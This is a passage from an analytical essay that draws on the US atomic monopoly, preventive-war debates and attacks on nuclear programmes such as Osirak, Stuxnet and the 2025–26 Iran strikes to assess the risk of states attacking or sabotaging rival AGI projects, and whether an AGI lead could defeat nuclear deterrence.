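| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 | 5 |

The bombs were weak by later standards. The 299 weapons of 1950 together had slightly less explosive power than the one hydrogen device the United States tested in November 1952. Each bomb weighed around 10,000 pounds, so only large bombers could carry it. In the early years, crews also had to assemble the bombs from stored parts.

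In October 1948 the US secretary of defense asked what an atomic offensive would achieve. A committee of six officers, two from each service, answered the following May in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). The report examined a war plan called TROJAN, which began with about thirty days of mainly atomic attacks on seventy urban areas. In 1948 the United States had fewer than seventy atomic bombs.

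The committee expected the attacks to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently. Up to 2.7 million of the 28 million people living in the target cities would die, and another 4 million would be injured or otherwise harmed. Oil refining would suffer badly, and aviation fuel would soon run short. But the committee thought the Soviet government would not surrender or lose control of the population, and most Soviet citizens would probably become more willing to fight. The Red Army would still be able to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East without serious impairment from the bombing, although shortages would weaken it later.

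Even this estimate was generous, because the committee had instructions to assume that every bomb would reach its target. A separate study was to examine whether the bombers would get through. The Joint Chiefs of Staff broadly agreed with the conclusions, but thought the speed and concentration of the damage would slow Soviet recovery considerably. They regarded the predictions about morale as informed opinion on a question nobody could settle.

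Harmon and colleagues still saw the bomb as the only means of doing serious damage to Soviet industry quickly, and they urged the government to prepare to deliver as many bombs as possible. But American planners now assumed that bombing alone would not defeat the Soviet Union. They wrote this into the next emergency war plan, Offtackle, which the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949. They expected the Western allies to be too weak to hold Western Europe. The allies would try to keep Britain and a foothold in North Africa, and then fight their way back as they had in 1944 and 1945. Holloway finds that neither side's military planners in these years thought the bomb could win a world war by itself.

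The atomic monopoly was therefore far from a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a full strategic monopoly from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries but not neutralize their nuclear deterrent. In 1948 the United States could not have subdued the Soviet Union, even though the Soviet Union had no nuclear deterrent. Stalin's conduct is evidence of how a lagging state behaves when the leader has a frightening new weapon but could not count on winning a war with it.

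### The Berlin blockade

The Soviet Union made its boldest challenge of the period while only the Americans had the bomb. Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet occupation zone of Germany, but American, British and French troops held its western half. On 24 June 1948, after the Western powers had introduced a new currency in their zones, Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals that supplied more than two million people in West Berlin.

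Stalin wanted above all to stop the West from building a separate German state. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, argues that Germany was the great exception to an otherwise stable arrangement in which each superpower accepted the other's control of half of Europe. Moscow could not let the West do as it liked in western Germany, which might one day become strong and independent. On this reading, Stalin took his largest risk over the issue that mattered most to him, and the American monopoly did not deter him.

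Truman responded in July by sending B-29s, the type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, to Europe. Holloway calls this the most overt use of the bomb to support American foreign policy, but these planes were not equipped to carry atomic weapons. The United States and Britain supplied West Berlin with food by air instead of sending an armed convoy by road. Soviet forces harassed the transport planes but did not shoot them down. Stalin lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949, the same date as the Harmon committee's report.

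It is hard to know what the bomb contributed to this outcome. Stalin chose a form of pressure that left any first shot to the Americans, and he stopped short of attacking the airlift, which fits Holloway's view that the bomb made him cautious as well as stubborn. But the Soviet Union had just lost more than twenty million people in a war and had reason to avoid another even without an American bomb. The airlift, unlike the B-29s, solved the immediate problem. The monopoly did not prevent the confrontation, though it may have limited how far it went.

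The Berlin blockade also made the Soviet position worse, showing that a lagging state that challenges the leader can give it a reason to extend its lead. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, the blockade and the creation of satellite states in Eastern Europe led Truman to emphasise atomic deterrence and helped to bring about NATO in April 1949. In September 1948 Truman endorsed NSC 30, a policy paper that required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons.

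The monopoly gave the Americans the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe while the Red Army was much stronger there, but it did not loosen Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Trachtenberg traces American policy in Eastern Europe to July 1945, when Secretary of State James Byrnes decided not to fight over the countries that Soviet armies already occupied and to keep Moscow out of the rest. The best candidate for successful coercion came a month later, when Truman refused Stalin an occupation zone on the Japanese island of Hokkaido and Stalin called off a landing there. Historians disagree about whether the bomb changed his mind.

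### The American debate over preventive war

Most of the people who talked about preventive attack in these years were in the United States and Britain, on the side that already had the bomb. This fits Fearon's commitment problem, because the leader was about to lose ground. Levy, in *Preventive War*, argues that a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke such an attack when it takes the rival across a major military threshold, above all the acquisition of nuclear weapons. By that reasoning, the late 1940s were very dangerous.

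The most famous advocate was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. But he usually argued that the West should threaten war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy, and fight only if it refused. He hoped the threat would be enough. Winston Churchill, then in opposition, also thought the West should exploit its monopoly while it lasted.

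*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) documents that several American officers agreed with them. General Orvil Anderson of the Air Force argued that an enemy building a force to destroy America had already committed an act of war, so destroying that force first would be self-defence. Admiral Ralph Ofstie was willing to "knock hell out of Moscow" with atomic bombs. In December 1947, an official board chaired by the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recommended that the United States rethink what counts as aggression and be prepared to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage.

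The Joint Chiefs passed the board's report to the White House and put brackets around these paragraphs so that Truman would consider them carefully. Defense Secretary James Forrestal attached a letter about possible legislation that would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Gentile points out that calling this "retaliation" hid a large change of policy, since the United States would be striking before it was attacked.

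Truman did not adopt the idea, and later wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". The best-known public calls for preventive war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews told an audience in Boston that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Shortly afterwards Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him as head of the Air War College.

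After the Soviet atomic test, Truman ordered a review of American strategy. The resulting report, NSC 68, reached him in April 1950. It warned that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack within four or five years, but it rejected striking first. It argued that an atomic attack probably would not make Moscow surrender, that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Eurasia, and that many Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant.

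Trachtenberg shows that NSC-68 called for a military build-up so large that the United States could force Soviet power to retreat without firing a shot. The document described containment without superior strength as "no more than a policy of bluff" (Dickinson College, *NSC-68 (1950)*). Paul Nitze, its main drafter, accepted that a policy of forcing Soviet retreat would increase the risk of general war. The government never carried it out. Washington decided on massive rearmament in late 1950, but the military balance took two years to shift, and by then Truman was leaving office. Under Eisenhower the government cut military spending, and by the end of 1954 it had settled for an essentially defensive strategy.

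Historians disagree about how close preventive war came to being a serious option. The strategist Bernard Brodie remembered it as a live issue for "a very small but earnest minority". Trachtenberg changed his mind during his research and concluded that the impulse was much stronger than most scholars had thought. Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012) reviewed his later essays in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*. Jervis suspected him of finding too much consistency in leaders who often improvise, and two of the reviewers questioned whether historians yet had enough documents to be confident.

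Richard Betts, another of the reviewers, objected that Trachtenberg gives too little weight to the difference between preventive and preemptive attack. The distinction affects how many people count as advocates of preventive war, because both ideas were called by that name. Anderson argued for preventive war in the strict sense, while some of the other officers were closer to preemption.

### Why the United States held back

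The simplest explanation for why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union is that it had too few bombs. An attack in 1948 would have started a long war instead of preventing one, and the Red Army would probably have taken much of Western Europe in the opening months. A president who accepted the Harmon committee's findings could have rejected the idea on military grounds alone, without any moral objection.

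This explains American restraint in 1948 much better than in 1952. In 1952 the United States had 841 weapons by the official count and the Soviet Union had an estimated 50, yet the United States still did not try to force a Soviet retreat. It did not use the bomb in Korea either. American officials who studied the possibility found few good targets and feared a wider war, and their NATO allies strongly opposed it. When Truman seemed to suggest in November 1950 that General MacArthur might use the bomb at his own discretion, the British prime minister flew to Washington for reassurance. But the Soviet arsenal was growing too, and by 1952 an American attack might have brought atomic retaliation against London or Paris, which makes it hard to separate the causes of American restraint.

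*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study held in a Pentagon archive, explains American restraint mainly by a strong moral aversion to starting wars. Gentile finds that this ideal made officers cryptic when they argued for striking first. But the aversion did not extend to causing enormous destruction in a war that Moscow had started. The same government had bombed Hiroshima and was planning to bomb seventy Soviet cities if war came, and one set of planners regarded civilian suffering there as a bonus.

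War-weariness made Washington less willing to begin a war but more dependent on atomic weapons if one came. After depression and war, Western voters wanted an end to rationing and austerity, and governments sent their armies home. This made a new war hard to justify to the public, but it also made the bomb more attractive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes atomic weapons as the logical choice for governments that could not afford large conventional forces.

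Uncertainty probably mattered more than either of these. American leaders did not know when the Soviets would have a bomb, and they expected it later than it came. They also could not be sure that Stalin would ever attack. The diplomat George Kennan thought him much less of an adventurer than Hitler, which implied that the United States could safely wait. To choose preventive war, leaders must be confident that the rival will become dangerous, that it will do so soon, and that fighting now would go better than fighting later. In 1948 the first two were in doubt, and American planners had good reason to doubt the third.

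The monopoly's military weakness is enough to explain why the United States did not attack before 1949. The other causes also discouraged an attack, and they became more important as the arsenal grew. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war has ever believed dominance to be achievable or safe. The paper argues against current American nuclear policy, but its claim fits the years after 1949, when the United States had hundreds of bombs and still found few ways to use them.

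### What would carry over to AGI

Stalin had fewer options than a state trailing in an AI race would have. He did not grasp the importance of the American project until it had succeeded, when it was too late to prevent it. He also had no good way of reaching the factories in Tennessee and Washington state that made the material for American bombs. China could launch cyberattacks on American data centres, and it already knows that American companies are trying to build AGI because they often say so publicly. The fact that Stalin raced instead of attacking is therefore weak evidence that China would do the same.

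The Soviet use of espionage is a better guide. Moscow used a physicist inside the main American weapons laboratory to copy the bomb. He could hardly have wrecked the Manhattan Project alone, but copying is still what Mueller's "fast follower" would do, and it helped the Soviet Union catch up years earlier than the United States expected. The spies' reports were accurate, but Stalin did not understand their importance until the bomb had destroyed a city. Chinese leaders might also fail to see the importance of accurate reports about an American AI system.

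The atomic race also had no equivalent of an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems help develop better AI systems. Owning bombs did not make it easier to design better ones, so the American head start gave Kurchatov no reason to fear that the gap was becoming impossible to close. Stalin could wait because he expected his scientists to succeed. A government without that expectation would be in a more dangerous position than Stalin was.

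The war-weariness that helped restrain the United States was specific to the 1940s and should not be expected again. The shortage of bombs, another reason for restraint, might have a parallel, because a state with AGI would still need time to turn it into weapons, but a finished AI model takes far less time to copy than a bomb takes to build. The Red Army's threat to Western Europe also discouraged an American attack, and China's nuclear arsenal is a stronger deterrent today. Uncertainty should restrain a state with AGI almost as much as it restrained the United States, and it could be greater because outsiders can't count AI capabilities as they can count bombs.

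Moral restraint would still discourage open war, but it would discourage sabotage much less. Americans recoiled from killing millions of people without provocation. Corrupting a training run might kill nobody, and the attacker could deny having done it. A government that would never have considered bombing Moscow in 1948 might readily approve such sabotage. The absence of an attack in the 1940s is therefore a stronger reason to expect restraint from military attack than from sabotage.

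The years just after the monopoly may be a closer comparison if the AI lead is only months. A laggard that reached AGI half a year late, with far less computing power to run it on, would resemble the Soviet Union of 1950, which had about five bombs against America's 299. Having the bomb changed Soviet policy less than one might expect. In September 1949, weeks after their first test, Soviet leaders told North Korea not to invade the South. Stalin reversed this in January 1950, apparently influenced more by the communist victory in China than by his own bomb. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, prefers a comparison with the late 1950s and early 1960s, when both superpowers were racing and neither had a monopoly, and uses it to argue for arms control.

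Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns that good historians embrace context and whatever cannot be generalised, which policymakers find unsatisfying. The warning applies especially here, because the main thing to explain is why a war did not happen. The atomic monopoly shows that a state can be the only owner of a revolutionary weapon and still fail to dictate terms. But too many causes of restraint were present at once to separate their effects, and nobody can test how 1948 would have gone if the United States had had five hundred bombs, or if Stalin had expected to wait until 1960 for his own.

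## Many cases: attacks on nuclear programmes, planned and carried out

The American atomic monopoly is a single case, but governments have since faced a related choice many times, as rivals set out to build a bomb. Some attacked, some planned attacks but dropped them, and most did nothing. Comparing their decisions gives a better idea of how often fear of a rival's progress leads to an attack, and which rivals are attacked.

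### When states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They counted an operation as an attack if a state used force against facilities connected with a weapons programme to delay the bomb, whether during a war or by surprise in peacetime.

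States were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or seriously plan to, when they had a history of violent conflict with the target country, when its government was highly authoritarian, and when the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. In 2020 other researchers re-ran the analysis with the original data and code, and got the same estimate for violent conflict as Fuhrmann and Kreps. That estimate is nearly three times its standard error, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size is very uncertain. Re-running the code does not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases well.

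There are few cases, and the number depends on the definition. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on countries without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. In the 1980s, for example, Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power plant at Bushehr as part of a campaign against economic targets. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, leaves out such campaigns and finds only three cases. One is the series of Allied raids on a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for the German nuclear programme. The others are Israel's bombing of reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, the only two in peacetime.

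In an early version of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation held states back from attacking nuclear programmes. They concluded that a government will accept serious consequences if it feels threatened enough.

In some individual cases, however, governments decided against attacking at least partly because they feared the consequences. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute, partly because officials feared condemnation abroad. In 2007 Israel's prime minister asked George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but refused because he expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Fuhrmann also writes that the United States spared Chinese and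 North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe.

The statistics and the cases may both be right. Fear of the consequences might seldom stop a frightened government from planning an attack, but might still determine whether a leader approves one. The study also excluded targets with nuclear weapons, whose retaliation would be worst.

### China, 1963 to 1969

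The best-documented plan that was never carried out is the American one against China's nuclear programme. One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that his government did much more than discuss preventing it.

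In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to coerce China. It included sabotage by agents from Taiwan, a naval blockade, conventional air attacks on nuclear facilities and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But the covering memo called open military force "unrealistic" unless the Soviet Union took part or at least approved. In June, according to a diary entry published in Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), a White House meeting touched on bombing the Chinese plants and presenting it as an accident.

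In July, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained, since those without such weapons shouted the loudest. In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach such distant sites without being shot down, and said he did not want another operation like the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

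While the military planned an attack, Robert Johnson, a State Department official, asked how much harm a Chinese bomb would do. He concluded in October 1963 that it would not change the balance of power in Asia. American forces could strike China but China could not strike the United States, so Beijing would probably keep its weapons to deter an attack on its own territory. In April 1964 he finished a second study, on the proposed attack. He thought it would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years, and that China would then rebuild underground with better air defences. American intelligence might not have found all the targets, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

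On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack alone, and the president agreed. They would consider bombing China's nuclear facilities only if the United States and China were already fighting. Ten days later McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sounded out the Soviet ambassador about joint action, without success. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

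It is hard to say which consideration settled the matter. Robert Johnson's studies made the threat look bearable, but Bundy thought they played down the political consequences of a Chinese bomb. The president was also running for re-election as the candidate of peace, and he wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam. Moscow's refusal ruled out the version of the plan that the Joint Chiefs thought most likely to work. Still, the United States was overwhelmingly stronger than China and had a president who had called the threat intolerable. It looked closely at attacking China before it had nuclear weapons, and decided to accept a Chinese bomb instead.

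The Americans were also mistaken about the programme they had planned to destroy. They assumed that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium and watched a suspected reactor at Baotou. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had judged unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish. A sabotage team sent to Baotou would have left that plant standing. CIA analysts had satellites and spy planes and were looking for large buildings in a desert, but in late August 1964 they still predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year. They were wrong by more than two months.

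Five years later, in August 1969, the Soviet Union threatened action against China's nuclear forces while Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border. Fuhrmann lists this as a case in which a state seriously considered an attack, whereas Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow meant it. The two governments opened border talks that October, so the threat may have achieved something without an attack. The Soviet Union did not attack China's nuclear arsenal, although the arsenal was small and vulnerable and the two countries had recently been fighting.

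### Osirak, and how much time an attack buys

In 2011, after studying why states attack nuclear programmes, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined what sixteen attacks between 1942 and 2007 had achieved. The peacetime raids delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. The wartime attacks achieved less, because the bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important facilities were. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the Norwegian heavy water plant and set back production by a few months.

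The attacks that worked best came well before the target was close to a bomb. But early attacks are also the hardest to justify in law, because the danger is not yet obvious.

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) explains that Israel's strikes succeeded in Iraq and Syria because each country had concentrated its programme in one place. Iraq also depended on foreign suppliers. France had sold it the Osirak reactor and refused to help the programme after the raid.

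Israel had worried for years about Osirak, Iraq's nuclear reactor, and in 1977 it suggested a joint attack to Iran, which declined. Iran bombed the reactor itself within days of Iraq's invasion in September 1980, but did little damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built "three, four, five bombs". Many American officials later agreed that the raid had spared them from facing a nuclear-armed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

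Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, judged the raid much less favourably. She found that it led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and inspectors were monitoring it. Iraq had wanted it for the experience, which it could have used later in a more suitable reactor. After the raid Iraq tried much harder to build a bomb, and a decade later it was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon when the Gulf War interrupted the work.

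She also found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, which partly supports the raid's defenders. The disagreement is largely about what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor, which nobody can observe. The raid probably gained years if he would have sought a bomb anyway, but if he was still undecided, it helped persuade him to seek one. The evidence of a much larger effort after 1981 is strong enough to reject the popular view that one raid ended the Iraqi programme.

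In her policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A beginner may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, but a country that has mastered the technology has invested more, can rebuild faster, and has a new reason to want a deterrent. By 2026 the leading AI developers were much more like an experienced nuclear state than like Iraq in 1981, so an attack on one of them would be more likely to intensify the work than to end it.

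### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the closest nuclear precedent for secretly spoiling an AI training run. It damaged centrifuges enriching uranium at Iran's Natanz plant by changing how fast they spun, while showing their operators normal readings. Suspicion fell on Israel and the United States, but neither admitted responsibility (Riedl and Runge, 2025). No war followed, and Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium.

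Fifteen years later, in June 2025, the two suspects, Israel and the United States, openly bombed Natanz. Israel was fighting a twelve-day war with Iran, and the United States joined in by attacking the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Trump said that the sites had been "totally obliterated". Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, thought the damage was severe but not total, and said that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months (Michigan Public, 2025). A preliminary American intelligence report also put the delay at only a few months. Later American and Israeli estimates ranged from one or two years to "several", according to The Algemeiner's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Believes Iran's Enriched Uranium Survived War With Israel* (2025).

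The uranium was harder to deal with than the buildings. Before the war Iran had a stockpile enriched to 60 percent, not far below the 90 percent usual for weapons. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged in late 2025 that this material had probably survived. Iran kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, so the IAEA had to rely on satellite images. On 27 February 2026 the IAEA reported regular activity there that it could not explain (Bloomberg Government, *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites*, 2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day.

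After three months of this second war, a diplomat told AFP that the IAEA had seen "no more movement" at Natanz and Isfahan since the war began, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* (June 2026). The article also cited a CNN report that Iran had reopened 50 of 69 bombed tunnel entrances at its underground missile bases, so Iran could evidently repair bomb damage when it chose to. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that Grossi told the UN Security Council in late October that he had no evidence of repairs to the damaged nuclear facilities. He was still asking for access to verify 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

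The attacks have therefore halted Iran's known enrichment for longer than the most pessimistic early estimates implied. It is unclear whether Iran was unable to rebuild or afraid to, because any visible repairs would probably have been bombed. The attackers also had to strike again after eight months, and they know less about Iran's uranium than they did before the first raid.

Fuhrmann and Kreps thought in 2012 that an attack on Iran was unlikely because Iran had spread out its facilities, had the expertise to rebuild them, and had never fought a direct war with Israel. By 2025 the last reason no longer held, because the two countries had fired on each other's territory twice in 2024. The forecast was wrong, but the 2025 attack fits the pattern behind it, in which violence between two states comes before an attack on a nuclear programme. The other two obstacles remained but did not prevent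 the attack. A government may strike even if it expects only a temporary gain, especially if it is willing to strike again.

### Do nuclear weapons protect a programme?

States appear to attack weaker countries that lack nuclear weapons and to hold back from attacking countries that have them. The main cases mostly fit this pattern.

| Years | Attacker or would-be attacker | Target | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | What happened |
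|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Allies | Germany, in Norway | No | Repeated raids cut heavy water supplies |
| 1963–64 | United States | China | Not until October 1964 | Washington planned an attack and dropped it |
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel | Possibly | Egypt planned an attack but did not make it |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Yes, a small arsenal | Moscow threatened an attack |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | No | Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor |
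| 1980s | India | Pakistan | Probably not | India approved an attack and called it off |
| 1991 | Iraq | Israel | Yes, undeclared | Iraqi missiles missed the Dimona reactor |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | No | Israel destroyed a reactor |
| 2010 | Suspected: Israel and United States | Iran | No | Stuxnet damaged centrifuges |
| 2025–26 | Israel and United States | Iran | No | Two wars damaged the main nuclear sites |

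The exception is Iraq's attack on Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme. Iraq was much weaker than Israel, which had nuclear weapons, but an American-led coalition was already bombing Iraq, so it had less to lose. According to Fuhrmann, Libya had wanted to attack Dimona in 1981 in revenge for Israel's attack on Osirak, but it needed help, and neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union was interested.

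Weak countries without nuclear weapons were not always attacked. The United States decided against attacking China in 1964, left the attack on Syria to Israel, and came close to war with North Korea in 1994 before settling for a deal. A country without nuclear weapons was easier to attack, but a potential attacker still had to fear its programme enough to think an attack worthwhile.

Fear of retaliation could explain the restraint towards nuclear-armed states, but so could the fact that a preventive attack loses much of its purpose once the target has the bomb. Both changes come at about the same time, so the nuclear cases cannot show which matters more. In an AGI race, they would come at different times. The United States and China have had nuclear weapons for decades, but neither would have finished its AGI project when the other was deciding whether to attack. The country that was behind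 would therefore have the full motive for prevention and face the full danger of retaliation.

The Soviet Union in 1969 came nearest to that position, because it might still have hoped to destroy China's small arsenal. It had a motive and a large military advantage but did not attack. This is only one case, though, and the evidence about what Soviet leaders intended is limited. A state behind in AI also could not hope to destroy the leading state's whole nuclear arsenal so easily.

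### The attacks that were never needed

Counting attacks is a poor way to measure how well threats work. Suppose that ten governments want a bomb and a powerful neighbour threatens to attack any that tries to build one. Seven give up, three carry on, and the neighbour bombs two of those three. A list of attacks would include only the two that were bombed, so the threat would look like a failure. The list would omit the seven governments that the threat deterred, and a historian might conclude that they had never wanted a bomb.

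North Korea in 1994 shows how hard it is to classify these cases. William Perry, the US defense secretary at the time, later said that his government had been prepared to risk a war to stop the North Korean nuclear programme. North Korea agreed that year to freeze the programme in return for benefits. The threat of war may have produced the agreement, or the benefits alone may have been enough. A table of attacks would count the case as restraint because the US did not attack, but it might be a temporary success for coercion.

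The same difficulty affects statistical studies. Signorino and Tarar (2006) point out that in deterrence each side acts on what it expects the other to do, but researchers usually test it with models that treat each decision separately. If the threat of strong retaliation deters most potential attackers, only very determined ones remain, and among them the threat will seem to make no difference. This might partly explain why Fuhrmann and Kreps found that retaliation did not deter. Signorino and Tarar instead model both sides' choices together, but this requires good information about threats and intentions, which governments rarely publish.

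Targets also adapt. Iran spread out its programme and buried part of it, probably because it had learned from the attacks on Iraq and Syria. A state that decides not to bomb Iran because the sites are too hard to destroy has been deterred by denial, but the only record of that decision may be classified.

Secrecy also hides some of the attacks that do happen. Horschig's data for *Turning a Blind Eye* cover preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023, including covert ones, but can include only those that somebody has discovered. The number of recorded attacks rose over time. Assassinations were the most common method, followed by air strikes, sabotage and cyber weapons. Studies that count only attacks on facilities miss the killing of scientists, so they understate how willing states are to interfere.

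This makes the evidence on MAIM hard to interpret. We would see no sabotage if the threat of it deterred every bid for AI dominance, but also if no state were willing to attack. The only way to tell these cases apart is to look for projects that governments slowed or abandoned because they feared an attack, and for attack plans that rivals prepared.

### A weaker state facing a nuclear-armed leader

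In most of these cases the attacker was the stronger side, trying to keep a weaker rival from catching up. An AI laggard would be attacking a state that was ahead. The nearest parallel is the Allied campaign in Norway. Britain and the United States feared that Germany was ahead of them in the race for the bomb, and they attacked the one plant they believed Germany could not do without. They were already fighting a total war against Germany, so the raids carried little extra risk. Germany never came close to a bomb, which shows that a state can turn to sabotage because it wrongly believes its rival is ahead.

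Relative strength matters mainly because it determines whether an attack can succeed and what the attacker risks. Fuhrmann gives the example of Zambia, which might have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s but could never have destroyed the facilities by itself. China, by contrast, has capable hackers and long-range weapons, though whether they could do lasting damage to data centres is a technical question. In 1964, when China had no bomb, the United States worried about Chinese retaliation against Taiwan and a few bases. China today would have to consider American retaliation against its own cities.

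The predictors from the 2010 study also fit the expected roles badly. Authoritarian governments are more likely to be targets, and every attack Fuhrmann lists on a country without nuclear weapons was against a non-democracy. By that measure, the United States is more likely to attack a Chinese AGI project than China is to attack an American one. The other two predictors apply in both directions, because the two countries fought each other in Korea and their interests diverge. However, the predictors reflect how threatened governments felt, and the Chinese Communist Party may feel threatened enough by a democratic rival with AGI to attack.

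A state that is behind may also attack too late. Sobek, Foster and Robison, in a study of armed conflict across many countries, found that the risk of being attacked rises as a state gets closer to nuclear weapons. Yet attacks on nuclear facilities have worked best when they came early. If governments facing an AGI project behave the same way, they will tend to wait until they are alarmed, and by then the leader may have spread its knowledge and computers too widely for an attack to achieve much. China's rivals in 1964 and Iran's in 2025 also had years to study fixed sites, whereas an AI project could change quickly.

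On this record, an open Chinese attack on American AI projects in peacetime looks unlikely, because no state has ever carried out such an attack on the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed rival. The record is much less reassuring about cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, which have become more common. But Stuxnet targeted Iran, which could not threaten nuclear retaliation, so it is a weaker precedent than it looks for sabotaging a nuclear-armed rival.

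War would remove much of the restraint on attacking a rival's programme. Most attacks on nuclear facilities took place during wars. President Johnson's advisers were willing to reconsider bombing China if fighting broke out, and Iraq fired at Dimona only when it was already losing a war. This supports Delaney's view that a war over Taiwan would make states more willing to consider attacking American data centres.

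## Technical assessment: could an AGI lead defeat a nuclear-armed rival?

The threat to a nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AGI depends largely on whether AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow it, could take away the state's second-strike capability. If neither could, a lagging China might lose markets, influence or even a naval war and still be too dangerous to conquer.

Hendrycks and colleagues list weapons that superintelligence might help a state build, and divide them by whether a rival's nuclear deterrent would survive them. The leading state might gain a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, new devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or much better drones. These would give it only subnuclear dominance, since a nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate.

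A decisive advantage would take more. The leader might make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could not hide. It might locate every mobile missile launcher, or build a missile defence that could stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues add elaborate AI-generated deceptions and weapons that nobody has thought of yet, but they say little about how a state would develop any of these.

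Aschenbrenner was more confident. He wrote in 2024 that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He imagined robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every missile an enemy could fire.

### How a lead might defeat a deterrent

The most detailed recent case is *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026). To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker must stop it from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any missiles that survive. The attacker's leaders must also overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible.

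The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender could add interceptors faster than the rival added missiles. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots.

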